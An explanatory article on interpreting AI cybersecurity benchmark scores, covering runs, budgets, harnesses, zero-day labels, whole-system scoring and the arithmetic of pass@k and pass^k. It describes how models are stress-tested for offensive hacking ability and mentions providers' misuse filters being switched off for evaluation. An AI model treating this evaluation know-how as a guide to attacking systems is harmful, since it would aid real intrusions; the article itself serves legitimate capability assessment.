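# How to read AI security benchmark scores: attempts, budgets, combined systems and definitions of success

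## What a security benchmark score records

An AI security benchmark is a fixed set of hacking problems with a rule for marking the answers. Companies that build language models run their models on these benchmarks before release, and government institutes and university groups also run them, to learn whether a model can find a mistake in a program, prove it is real, or use it to break in. The same skill helps defenders fix security holes and attackers exploit them. Some scores have direct consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that family of models in July, lists two benchmarks as tests of whether a model has "High" cyber capability, a rating that brings stricter safeguards.

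A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its owner never meant to allow. A proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw is real, often by crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as a protected file or code execution (making the target run instructions the attacker chooses). Getting from a crash to code execution can take much more work, and benchmarks differ in how far an attempt must get to count as a success.

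### One run, from start to finish

A task is one problem in a benchmark, and a run is one complete try at a task from a fresh start. Papers also call a run an "attempt", "trial", "rollout" or "seed". *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a run more clearly than most papers. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of people break into deliberately vulnerable systems to recover a secret string called the flag.

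A Cybench task gives the agent a short description of the goal, for example to capture the flag on a named server. It also provides starter files, often including the source code of the program under attack. The test software runs the target in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A second container is the attacker's machine, which runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. In one task, the agent receives a copy of a vulnerable web server's files, but the copy contains only a dummy flag. The real flag is on the live server, so the agent has to attack that server to get it.

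A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. The model and harness together make an agent. Cybench's harness works in repeated turns, each with three steps. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command. The harness runs the command in the container and collects the output. It then adds the response and the output to the memory. Zhang and colleagues set the harness to keep only the opening instructions and the last three turns in memory. The model could not see anything older, which could easily make it fail a task.

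Every run also has a budget. Cybench limits the number of turns, while other benchmarks limit elapsed time, money, or the number of tokens (short words or parts of words) that the model reads and writes. The run ends when the agent submits an answer, gives up or runs out of budget.

The grader comes last, and can be a program, a model or a person. Cybench uses a program that compares the answer with the real flag and returns 1 or 0. Because so many runs in 2024 ended in 0, Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the mistake. In their worked example, an agent using GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the final one. That run scores 0.8 if the grader counts the share of questions answered correctly, and 1 if it counts only the final answer.

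### From runs to a percentage

In the simplest case, the agent gets one run per task, and the score is the share of tasks it solves. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a single two-hour run at each of 898 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them, or 17.5%.

Models behave differently from one run to the next, so many evaluators repeat each task and combine the results. One common score is pass@1, the chance that a single run solves a task, averaged over tasks. Another counts a task as solved if any of its runs succeeded. These two scores can differ widely. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 long attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 7 of the 11 (64%) at least once, while its average success rate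 across attempts was 28%.

On long tasks, evaluators must also choose whether to credit partial progress. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all 10. Its score is 30% if only complete attacks count, or 69% if the score is the average share of steps completed.

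A benchmark with few tasks can give only coarse percentages. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws in web applications, so the 2.5% scored by an agent built for Cybench represents one flaw. Small task sets also leave wide margins of error. On the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, OpenAI reports 95.0% ± 9.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.0% ± 11.6 for the earlier GPT-5.5. The margins overlap, so chance could account for much of the ten-point difference.

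### Known flaws and zero-days

Most security benchmarks use known flaws, which somebody has already reported and usually fixed. Many have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Once a fix is public, security people call the flaw a "one-day" or "N-day". Attackers can study the fix and target anyone who hasn't installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and has therefore had no days to fix.

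Benchmark builders like to use known flaws because the answers already exist. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,507 flaws from open-source projects into tasks. For each flaw, the builders had the faulty version, the fixed version and an input that triggers the flaw, so a program can check whether an agent's input crashes the faulty version but not the fixed one. Discovering new flaws is much harder to score. An earlier *CyberGym* paper (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites advice from research on fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with masses of random inputs, to repeat each discovery experiment 30 times for 24 hours each. This would be prohibitively expensive with AI agents.

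The label "zero-day" on a score can mislead. CVE-Bench tests agents on 40 flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and gives them the public description of each flaw in its "one-day" setting but not in its "zero-day" setting. Withholding the description simulates an attacker who starts with nothing, but the flaws are still public, and training data that runs past June 2024 may include information about them.

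Irregular's *FrontierCyber* comes closer to testing real discovery. Its challenges use current phones, routers, databases and other off-the-shelf systems, with their normal defences in place and no planted flaws. The agent gets a starting position and an objective, and a hidden flag proves that it arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and along the way found zero-days in a widely used database server and in several current phone models. Each such find uses up the challenge, because after disclosure the same challenge tests the exploitation of a known flaw. Irregular therefore compares two models only if they ran on the same version of the suite at the same time. (The suite also includes some deliberately outdated systems with known flaws, which the company marks as such.)

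One of the 19 successes is hard to classify. A developer had merged a bug fix into a project's main code 55 minutes before the run began. The model noticed the fix, suspected that the installed version still had a security problem, and captured the flag five hours after the merge. The fix reached users in a release four days later. Irregular calls this an "ε-day". The flaw was still unpatched in every installed copy, but the fix gave the model a clue that a true discoverer would not have had.

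### What the main benchmarks ask for

Benchmarks differ most in how much the agent knows at the start and what it must achieve. Three of them draw on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, but differ in both respects. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the part of the source code to search and the type of flaw to look for, and the agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In ExploitGym, the agent already has such an input and must turn it into code execution. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) supplies the patch that fixed the flaw and checks for 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code up to code execution. A model could do well on *SEC-bench Pro* and poorly on the other two.

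Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether an agent can carry out a long sequence of steps. The Last Ones is a 32-step range in which the agent has to move from machine to machine until it can extract data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. The range has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The scenarios in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* have a similar purpose but add simulated employees and monitoring tools that react. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot see them in training.

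| Benchmark | Size | The agent starts with | The agent must | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 tasks | A goal, starter files, often a live server | Recover a flag | Zhang and colleagues |
| AI Security Institute capture-the-flag suite | Four difficulty levels | A weak target system | Recover a flag | AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI capture-the-flag set | 63 tasks | A Linux machine with common attack tools | Recover a flag | OpenAI |
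| CVE-Bench | 40 web flaws | The application's address; in one setting, a description of the flaw | Achieve any one of eight kinds of attack | Zhu and colleagues |
| CyberGym (main setting) | 1,507 flaws | A description of the flaw and the unfixed code | Crash the old version but not the fixed one | Wang and colleagues |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 flaws in two browser engines and Linux | Source code, type of flaw, expected error | Trigger the target flaw | Lee and colleagues |
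| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and Linux | Source code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw | Achieve code execution through that flaw | Wang and colleagues |
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 flaws | Source code, a description, the patch | Demonstrate up to 16 capabilities | Lee and Brumley |
| The Last Ones | One network, 32 steps | Access to the network and attack tools | Extract protected data | AI Security Institute |
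| FrontierCyber | 197 challenges in the GPT-5.6 Sol test | A real system and a fixed starting position | Reach a set objective by any route | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench | 11 scenarios in the same test | A simulated organisation | Carry out a multi-stage attack | Irregular |
| Atomic Challenges | 22 medium and hard tasks in the same test | One narrow problem | Meet a single objective | Irregular |

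The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran a May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro with 183 flaws, all in browser engines, whereas the version in the table has 344, including 137 from Linux. OpenAI describes ExploitGym as having 869 tasks, but the benchmark's paper gives 898.

Scores also go out of date much faster than tasks. In 2024 the best models on Cybench, working without hints, solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes; the hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. The top agents on CyberGym scored about 20% at its launch in June 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, according to the security company depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. OpenAI replaced its original capture-the-flag set because its models had solved most of it. The new set has 63 public challenges, picked because GPT-5.3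 Codex rarely solved them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on it.

### Six facts to read beside a score

A percentage from any of these benchmarks means little without six facts about how the evaluators produced it.

1. **What was evaluated.** The harness always takes the test along with the model, and some systems combine several models. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a fuller terminal or web search on Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.
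2. **How many runs.** This includes the rule for combining them, as Irregular's 64% and 28% show.
3. **Which budget.** The AI Security Institute allows up to 2.5 million tokens a run on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its ranges.
4. **What the agent was told.** CyberGym has four levels of help. At the lowest the agent sees only the source code, and at the highest it also gets a description, a record of the crash and the fix itself.
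5. **Which protections and safeguards were on.** Protections are the target's own defences, such as randomised memory addresses. Safeguards are the model provider's refusals and filters against misuse. Wang and colleagues switched off the protections and the providers' filters for ExploitGym's main results, while Lee and Brumley left V8's sandbox on.
6. **What counted as success.** The answer may be a crash, a flag, code execution or some step in between.

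OpenAI's CVE-Bench result for the GPT-5.6 models is a good exercise because the system card describes the protocol in more detail than many reports do. The entries below come from the card's CVE-Bench section, except the rule for success, which Zhu and colleagues built into the benchmark.

| Fact | OpenAI's CVE-Bench test of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| What was evaluated | The GPT-5.6 models; no description of the harness |
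| How many runs | Three per task on 34 of the 40 tasks, reported as pass@1 |
| Which budget | No limit on time, turns or tokens given |
| What the agent was told | A general description of the job; no source code and no description of the flaw |
| Which protections and safeguards were on | Not stated |
| What counted as success | Any one of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or logging in as administrator |

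At a given setting, each model attempts each of the 34 tasks three times, making 102 runs. A task solved in two of its three runs adds two thirds of a point to the total, which OpenAI divides by 34. OpenAI says it chose pass@1 because its experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, so it wants to know whether a model exploits them consistently. A model that needs many tries costs more to use and is easier for a defender to notice.

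OpenAI left out six of the 40 tasks because of technical trouble in setting up the benchmark. A model that solved 17 of the remaining 34 would score 50%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%, depending on how many of the missing six it solved. The failure to report a budget is a more serious gap. OpenAI clearly knows that budgets matter, since the same card plots its ExploitGym results against output tokens under two-hour and six-hour limits.

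Zhu and colleagues' best result on CVE-Bench, from 2025, was 13%. It came from teams of agents that had a specialised tool for attacking databases, a description of the flaw and five attempts per task. OpenAI's models had no description and were scored by pass@1, which gives no extra credit for a second or third try. The two results come from different agents under different rules, so readers cannot attribute the gap to better models alone.

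## Three views of what a score should measure

Evaluators score the same benchmark in different ways partly because they want to learn different things from it. Three views recur in the published work. On the ordinary-run view, a score should measure what a model achieves in one normal run, under the same conditions as every other model. On the ceiling view, it should measure the most a model can do with many tries and a large budget. On the whole-system view, it should measure the complete product, including all its models and software, because that is what people deploy.

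### One ordinary run, the same for every model

The case for the ordinary-run view rests mainly on consistency, cost and the risk of detection, which were also OpenAI's reasons for scoring CVE-Bench by pass@1. Suppose two models spend the same amount on each run, but one always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in ten. The unreliable model costs ten times as much per break-in. It also makes nine failed attacks for every successful one, and defenders can use software to look for repeated attempts.

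How much this matters depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that keep a memory of failed attempts from targets that an attacker can reset. Its formal description of an attack sets the number of tries against a target with a memory to one. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords has such a memory, so a pass@1 score suits it. An attacker can restart a program on their own computer as often as they like, so a score over many runs is more suitable there.

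Reliability also matters to people who use agents lawfully. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles 70% of flight rebookings correctly. The agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 34% chance of handling three requests in a row without a mistake. For agents that work without supervision, the paper recommends the stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k runs succeed. This measure is relevant to a security team that leaves an agent to check its software overnight.

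The ordinary-run view also calls for equal conditions, which Lee and Brumley argue for in ExploitBench. ExploitGym ran each model in a command-line tool supplied by a vendor, such as OpenAI's Codex, so each score measures the model and the tool together. Lee and Brumley wrote their own small harness and ran all nine models in it with the same instructions, tools and limit on turns. They argue that any differences are therefore "directly attributable to the model, not the harness".

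Lee and Brumley also decided against coaching the models in their main test. In early trials, some models stopped before they had succeeded or used up their turns, so Lee and Brumley wrote automatic reminders. A model gets a reminder to submit something if it has gone fifty turns without doing so, a warning when three quarters of its turns are gone, and a request to continue if it stops early. Lee and Brumley report the coached runs separately because some models ignore the reminders, so a score that included the coaching would partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Their second reason is that developers increasingly use benchmarks to train models as well as to test them, and a model rewarded for coached successes would learn to depend on the coaching.

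Lee and Brumley limit turns rather than money or hours for similar reasons. A model's price and the speed of its provider's service have nothing to do with its skill at hacking. Prices vary about tenfold among the models they tested, and a provider's service may happen to be slow on the day of the test.

Equal conditions can still favour some models. Lee and Brumley call a turn the same unit of effort for every model, but report that the amount of text per turn varied roughly threefold. A harness without coaching favours models that persist unprompted, whereas in real use somebody would probably tell the model to carry on. The AI Security Institute (AISI) objects more broadly to fixed budgets. Longer tasks need more computing, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, so a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more than older ones from a bigger budget,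 so giving every model the same limit can hide part of a newer model's lead.

Lee and Brumley acknowledge that other conditions matter. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they describe that result as the practical ceiling for attackers, who would use the same tool. They defend the uniform harness by arguing that the choice of model mattered far more: Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of 41 flaws, while moving GPT-5.5 to Codex raised its total from none to one. They also found that failed runs did not cluster at the turn limit, which suggests that the models did not simply need more turns. This is a good defence for the models they tested, whose scores were very far apart, but the harness could easily decide which of two closely matched models ranks first.

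### The most a model can do

An attacker may need only one success. Wei and colleagues point out that hacking suits repeated attempts unusually well because attackers can tell when they have succeeded. For example, someone who breaks into a server can read a file that was previously closed to them. Attackers can run an agent repeatedly and keep only the successful attempt. They may also have the money to do so, since ransomware alone brings attackers an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

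Attackers don't have to use an agent in the form its developer tested. They can allow it longer runs, retrain the model or change the harness. Wei and colleagues showed that only eight hours of computing on one high-end processor could raise an agent's success rate on a set of student hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point. They used a fairly small open model that is much weaker than today's best, so the gain may not be the same size for stronger models, but those models also seem to benefit from more computing. AISI and Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

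Small budgets can therefore mislead officials who have to decide whether a model is safe to release. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens per run but might solve 30% with fifty million. Anyone who saw only the lower figure could conclude that the model was below a danger threshold when it was above it. AISI says decision-makers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets". Falling prices strengthen the argument, since a run that only a government can afford today may be within a criminal's means in a year or two.

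OpenAI's safety rules depend on what a model is able to do. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement about the model GPT-6 Astra, says a model meets the threshold for the company's highest cyber rating, "Critical", if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. To show that a model can do neither, OpenAI has to give it a real chance to succeed.

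For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used an internal test called VulnLMP. The model investigated widely used software, including browsers, in campaigns that lasted several days and followed many leads in parallel. It found promising flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI took this as evidence that Sol was below Critical. The failure is stronger evidence than a failure in a two-hour run would be, because the model had plenty of time. OpenAI concluded that the main problem was poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them, not a lack of searching. More runs would help less with poor judgement than with a search that was too narrow.

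Lee and Brumley take the ceiling view when they count successes. They insist on equal conditions, but their headline figure counts everything a model achieved in any of three runs. They chose this union score to find out whether a model can demonstrate a capability at all within the turn limit.

Critics can reasonably ask where the ceiling is, because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to its success rates. If scores keep rising like that, the "ceiling" is only the score at the largest budget tested. Lee and Brumley's ceiling comes from three runs of 300 turns, which a determined attacker could exceed. OpenAI concedes the general point in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes evaluation results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

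AISI publishes a curve of scores against budgets and looks for the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. It calls this the "minimum informative budget" and is still working out how to define it. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is best read as a minimum.

Irregular has proposed a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when budgets are so small that almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants successes at the best price. The model may be able to do more with a larger budget, and a rich attacker might pay more per success to reach one valuable target.

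A more basic objection is that counting the best of many runs rewards unreliable models, and that many real targets allow only one try. Wei and colleagues accept the second point but argue that the one-try limit protects targets less than it seems to. An attacker may be able to study the target, build a copy and practise on it before the real attempt, so the defender would see none of the failures. This works only if the copy is good enough, and a large company's network is much harder to copy than a single program.

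### The system that people deploy

Microsoft, TrendAI and depthfirst argue that the software around a model deserves much more attention than it gets. All three sell security systems built from models and surrounding software, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. (OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, and have the opposite interest.)

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents that run on several models. Some agents look for possible flaws, some argue for and against each candidate, and some try to build an input that proves the flaw is real. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says, "The model is one input. The system is the product." It also invites readers to sign up for a private preview.

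Microsoft gives three reasons for this view. First, a model may not be able to see a flaw by looking at one piece of code. The company describes a Windows flaw spread across six files, where the best evidence of the mistake was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere. Software has to set up that comparison for the model. Second, every finding at Microsoft goes to an engineer, so a tool that produces many false alarms wastes expensive engineering time, and a score for finding flaws barely reflects that problem. Third, new models arrive every few months, while the checks, plug-ins and settings around them can stay in place. Microsoft advises buyers to ask what a tool does with its model and what will still work when the next model arrives.

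In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who heads the MDASH team, explained why it uses specialised agents. A general agent told to "find bugs" spends a long time working out what to look for, and a single prompt that lists every kind of flaw distracts it. A specialised agent looks for one kind and ignores the rest. But Kim also said that a general model running constantly alongside the specialists catches more than half of all the bugs, mostly the shallower ones. The specialists are therefore useful largely for finding harder bugs, and a simple count of bugs would understate their value.

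TrendAI puts more weight on memory. Its system, AESIR, records what worked on earlier tasks and uses it on later ones. It also tries cheap conventional methods before using any of its seven language models, and about 30% of its successful proofs on CyberGym involved no language model. According to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. But on the leaderboard in the same article, AESIR was only about 12 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap may understate what the rest of the system added, because AESIR relied mainly on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

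TrendAI also argues that no single model is enough, because the CyberGym paper found that different agent frameworks had less than half of their successes in common. But a framework is the software around the model, so the finding is a reason to try different frameworks. TrendAI goes beyond this evidence when it concludes that different models solve different problems.

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* gives the best example of how software can hold a model back. The company's agent would write a plausible proof of concept for a CyberGym task, see that the program hadn't crashed, decide that the testing software must be broken, and stop exploring. When the developers explained to the agent how the testing software worked, it kept trying, and its success rate rose considerably. Someone who had seen only the earlier score might have blamed the model for a failure that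 a better explanation could fix. depthfirst describes gains from better models and gains from better systems as "additive rather than competing".

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, raise the main objection to whole-system scores, which is that the scores don't show what produced the result. They distinguish the contribution of the specialised security software from those of the model and of a general coding agent, which can read files, write a script, run it and try again. New security systems often come with new models, so a higher score could be due to either. Dhakal and colleagues want developers to run a plain coding agent with the same model and a comparable budget, and to claim credit only for the difference in scores.

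When Dhakal and colleagues made such comparisons on 104 web hacking tasks, the specialised systems had some advantage. But plain agents solved a large share of the tasks, and the combined results of several plain-agent runs matched or beat some of the published system scores. This is a problem for the whole-system view because a system that sends many agents to look at the same program is also making many attempts, so some of the benefit credited to its design may come from the extra attempts.

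The companies' own evidence doesn't settle the matter. Microsoft explains why single-model systems missed two of the Windows flaws that MDASH found, but it describes no test in which such a system examined the same code. AESIR went through 60 rounds of development, and its successes on some tasks supplied starting points for others, which a model seeing each task for the first time doesn't have. depthfirst, which designed its system for CyberGym, concedes in a footnote that its result is not directly comparable with those of more general agents. It regards this as further evidence that system design matters. That is fair, but designing for CyberGym also makes the score less useful to anyone whose work doesn't resemble the benchmark.

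Supporters of the whole-system view can reply that customers buy the whole product and have little reason to care which part earned the score. This is a strong reply for someone choosing a product, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to build a complicated system or just run a good coding agent several times. Microsoft is better placed than most companies to answer that question, since it says that trying a new model in MDASH takes one configuration change. Testing MDASH with several models would show how much the model contributes, and testing a plain agent with the same models would show how much MDASH adds.

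### Different scores for different purposes

Evaluators often use more than one of these views, sometimes in the same document. In July, OpenAI used pass@1 on CVE-Bench to test whether its models could exploit easy flaws consistently. It also let GPT-5.6 Sol work for days to test whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. The two views are compatible because a model can be unreliable at easy tasks and still occasionally do something very dangerous.

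| Test | What the evaluators wanted to know | What they counted | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (OpenAI) | Does the model exploit fairly easy flaws consistently? | Average success over three runs per task | Ordinary run |
| VulnLMP (OpenAI) | Is the model below the Critical threshold? | Confirmed results from campaigns of several days | Ceiling |
| ExploitBench, main test (Lee and Brumley) | How far can each model get under equal conditions? | Everything achieved in any of three runs | Ordinary conditions, ceiling count |
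| ExploitBench in Codex (Lee and Brumley) | Does the vendor's own tool change the result? | Everything achieved in any of three runs | Whole system |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Can the model work out what a program does without its source code? | pass@1 and pass@4 | Ordinary run and ceiling |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Can the model carry out long attacks? | Average success rate, and scenarios solved at least once | Ordinary run and ceiling |

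By September, OpenAI had dropped CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag set because its models had become too good at them, and had also replaced VulnLMP. To decide whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical, it combined benchmarks with long attacks on real software, supervised by its own security experts. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. OpenAI ran Astra in the standard version of Codex and let it use up to 64 subagents, helper agents that take on parts of the work. This tested both the model's ceiling and a whole system that OpenAI sells.

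Publishing two scores is often better than choosing one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The first figure is more useful to someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying, and the second to someone who wants to know how often an attack would work. AISI similarly plans to report both the hardest tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them, at several budgets.

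### Where the views part

**Do extra runs reveal ability or luck?** *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a score with two limits, the number of runs (k) and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each run (T). Chance has a large effect on the score when k is small. As k grows, the score approaches a yes-or-no measure of whether the model can ever solve the task within T rounds, so even a model that succeeds in one run out of a hundred will eventually get a "yes".

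Whether a lucky success should count depends on who has to recognise it. An attacker who can see that a stolen file is real doesn't care whether the agent got it by skill or luck, but a developer who receives a hundred bug reports, only one of them genuine, still has to find that one. This is why Microsoft puts so much effort into checking. It may also explain why AISI finds that extra computing helps most on tasks where an agent can check its own work.

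**What budget is fair?** Lee and Brumley's turn limit is fair to models with expensive or slow providers. But attackers spend money and time, so a model that can do the same job for a tenth of the price poses a greater threat. A budget that is fair between models can therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could afford. Cost per success is a better guide, although it changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

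Dhakal and colleagues need to know who deserves credit for a combined result because they want to learn which designs work, while a customer mostly doesn't need to know. It is less obvious whether a government assessing a new model does. MDASH got its CyberGym score in May with generally available models. If other people can build similar systems around a released model, the results of those systems are evidence about what its release makes possible, even if the model's developer did none of the extra work. The ceiling view and the whole-system view are similar in this case.

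A score's meaning depends on what counts as success and what the target is. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that the system scored 96% on CyberGym, using the benchmark's "any crash" measure. TrendAI's 97% follows the stricter rule that the fixed version of the program must not crash, so the one-point gap between the two scores means very little. Kim himself says there is a huge difference between making a program crash and taking control of it. Lee and Brumley warn that even their code-execution results are not rates of success in real attacks. Their tests don't require a model to evade security software or to cope with an unexpected version of the program.

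Evaluators also disagree about what makes a target hard. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold partly because the model broke into a browser and an operating system that the company describes as hardened. Irregular tested the same model on its own set of real systems and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Neither company names all its targets, so readers can't check whether the two mean the same thing by "hardened".

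## What repeated runs do to a score

An evaluator who has run a model ten times on every task can publish several very different percentages from the same results. How much they differ depends on the model, the tasks and the number of runs. The difference between the ordinary-run view and the ceiling view is mainly which of these percentages to put first.

### Four scores from the same runs

If a model tries one task ten times and succeeds twice, its pass@1 on that task is 20%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A union score counts every goal reached in any of the runs. This matters most on tasks with partial credit, where one run may reach some of the goals and another the rest.

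To get pass@5 from these ten runs, imagine writing each result on a card and drawing five cards at random. There are 252 possible hands. Of these, 56 contain only failures, and every other hand has at least one success. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. For c successes in n runs, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021, in a paper on language models that write code, and it is still standard.

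The same cards can be used to calculate pass^k, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Only one of the 45 possible pairs of cards contains both successes, so pass^2 is 1/45, or about 2%. To score a whole benchmark, the evaluator does the calculation for each task and averages the results.

Calculating pass@k and pass^k directly from the observed success rate makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, on average. For the observed rate of 20%, this shortcut gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8^5, or only 67%. The observed rate can be above or below the model's true rate, and these errors no longer cancel out once the formula applies an exponent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used the shortcut for pass^20 after running models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The paper reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on just 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

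The standard formula can't give pass@10 from three runs, and *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models on Chinese chess, warns against extrapolating from three trials to more. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so it doesn't suit a system that remembers its earlier attempts.

Finally, n in the pass@k formula has to be the number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an example in which a program counts unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) instead. Two hypothetical agents each submitted one piece of code that passed 40% of its tests. The formula gave a pass@5 of 97.6% to the agent with ten tests and 100% to the agent with five. Both figures are meaningless because each agent made only one attempt.

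### An average of three and the best of three

OpenAI's CVE-Bench score, labeled "pass@1 over 3 rollouts", is an average. Extra runs make it more precise but don't raise it.

The cloud security company Wiz also uses three runs per challenge in *Cyber Model Arena*, its comparison of coding agents on security challenges. But Wiz keeps the best of the three results and calls the score pass@3. A model that solved every challenge in exactly one of its three runs would score 33% under OpenAI's rule and 100% under Wiz's.

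The top agent in Wiz's general ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, scores 47.6%. Its average over the three runs could be from 15.9%, if it never solved the same challenge twice, to 47.6%, if all three runs solved the same challenges. Wiz's table doesn't show where in that range the average falls.

A pass@1 label can also leave unclear how many runs the evaluator did. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs. A pass@1 score from one run estimates the same quantity as one averaged over ten runs, but is much noisier.

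Even specialists confuse pass@k with pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored "61% pass@1 but 25% pass@8" on τ-bench's retail tasks. The second figure must be pass^8, because a model can't be less likely to succeed at least once in eight runs than in one. Readers can check the labels in any table the same way, since pass@k never falls as k grows and pass^k never rises.

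### Why extra runs help some models more than others

Two models with the same pass@1 can gain very different amounts from extra runs. For example, one model might solve each of ten tasks half the time, while another always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but only the first model can solve more tasks with extra runs.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
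|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, each solved half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Five tasks always solved, five never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When almost every failure is bad luck, another try usually fixes it. When a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, more tries change nothing. Most real benchmarks fall in between. For a given pass@1, extra runs help most when all tasks are equally hard for the model. Any unevenness lowers pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) and raises pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). Calculating pass@4 or pass@10 from a published pass@1 as if all tasks were equally hard therefore gives an upper limit.

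SRE-Bench shows how far below that limit a real result can be. The benchmark tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts wrote 19 programs from scratch and compiled them into 262 versions, with and without protections against analysis. Each version has six objectives, and a run counts as a full solution only if it meets all six.

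OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the 262 versions in SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every version had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts, leaving about 10 versions unsolved instead of 82.

Results for the different kinds of program explain most of the gap. The table combines the figures that Spence and colleagues give for each programming language.

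| Kind of program | Versions | GPT-5.6 Sol, pass@1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94.1% | 100% |
| File formats | 64 | 93.8% | 100% |
| Malware | 64 | 20.3% | 48.4% |
| Games | 64 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% |

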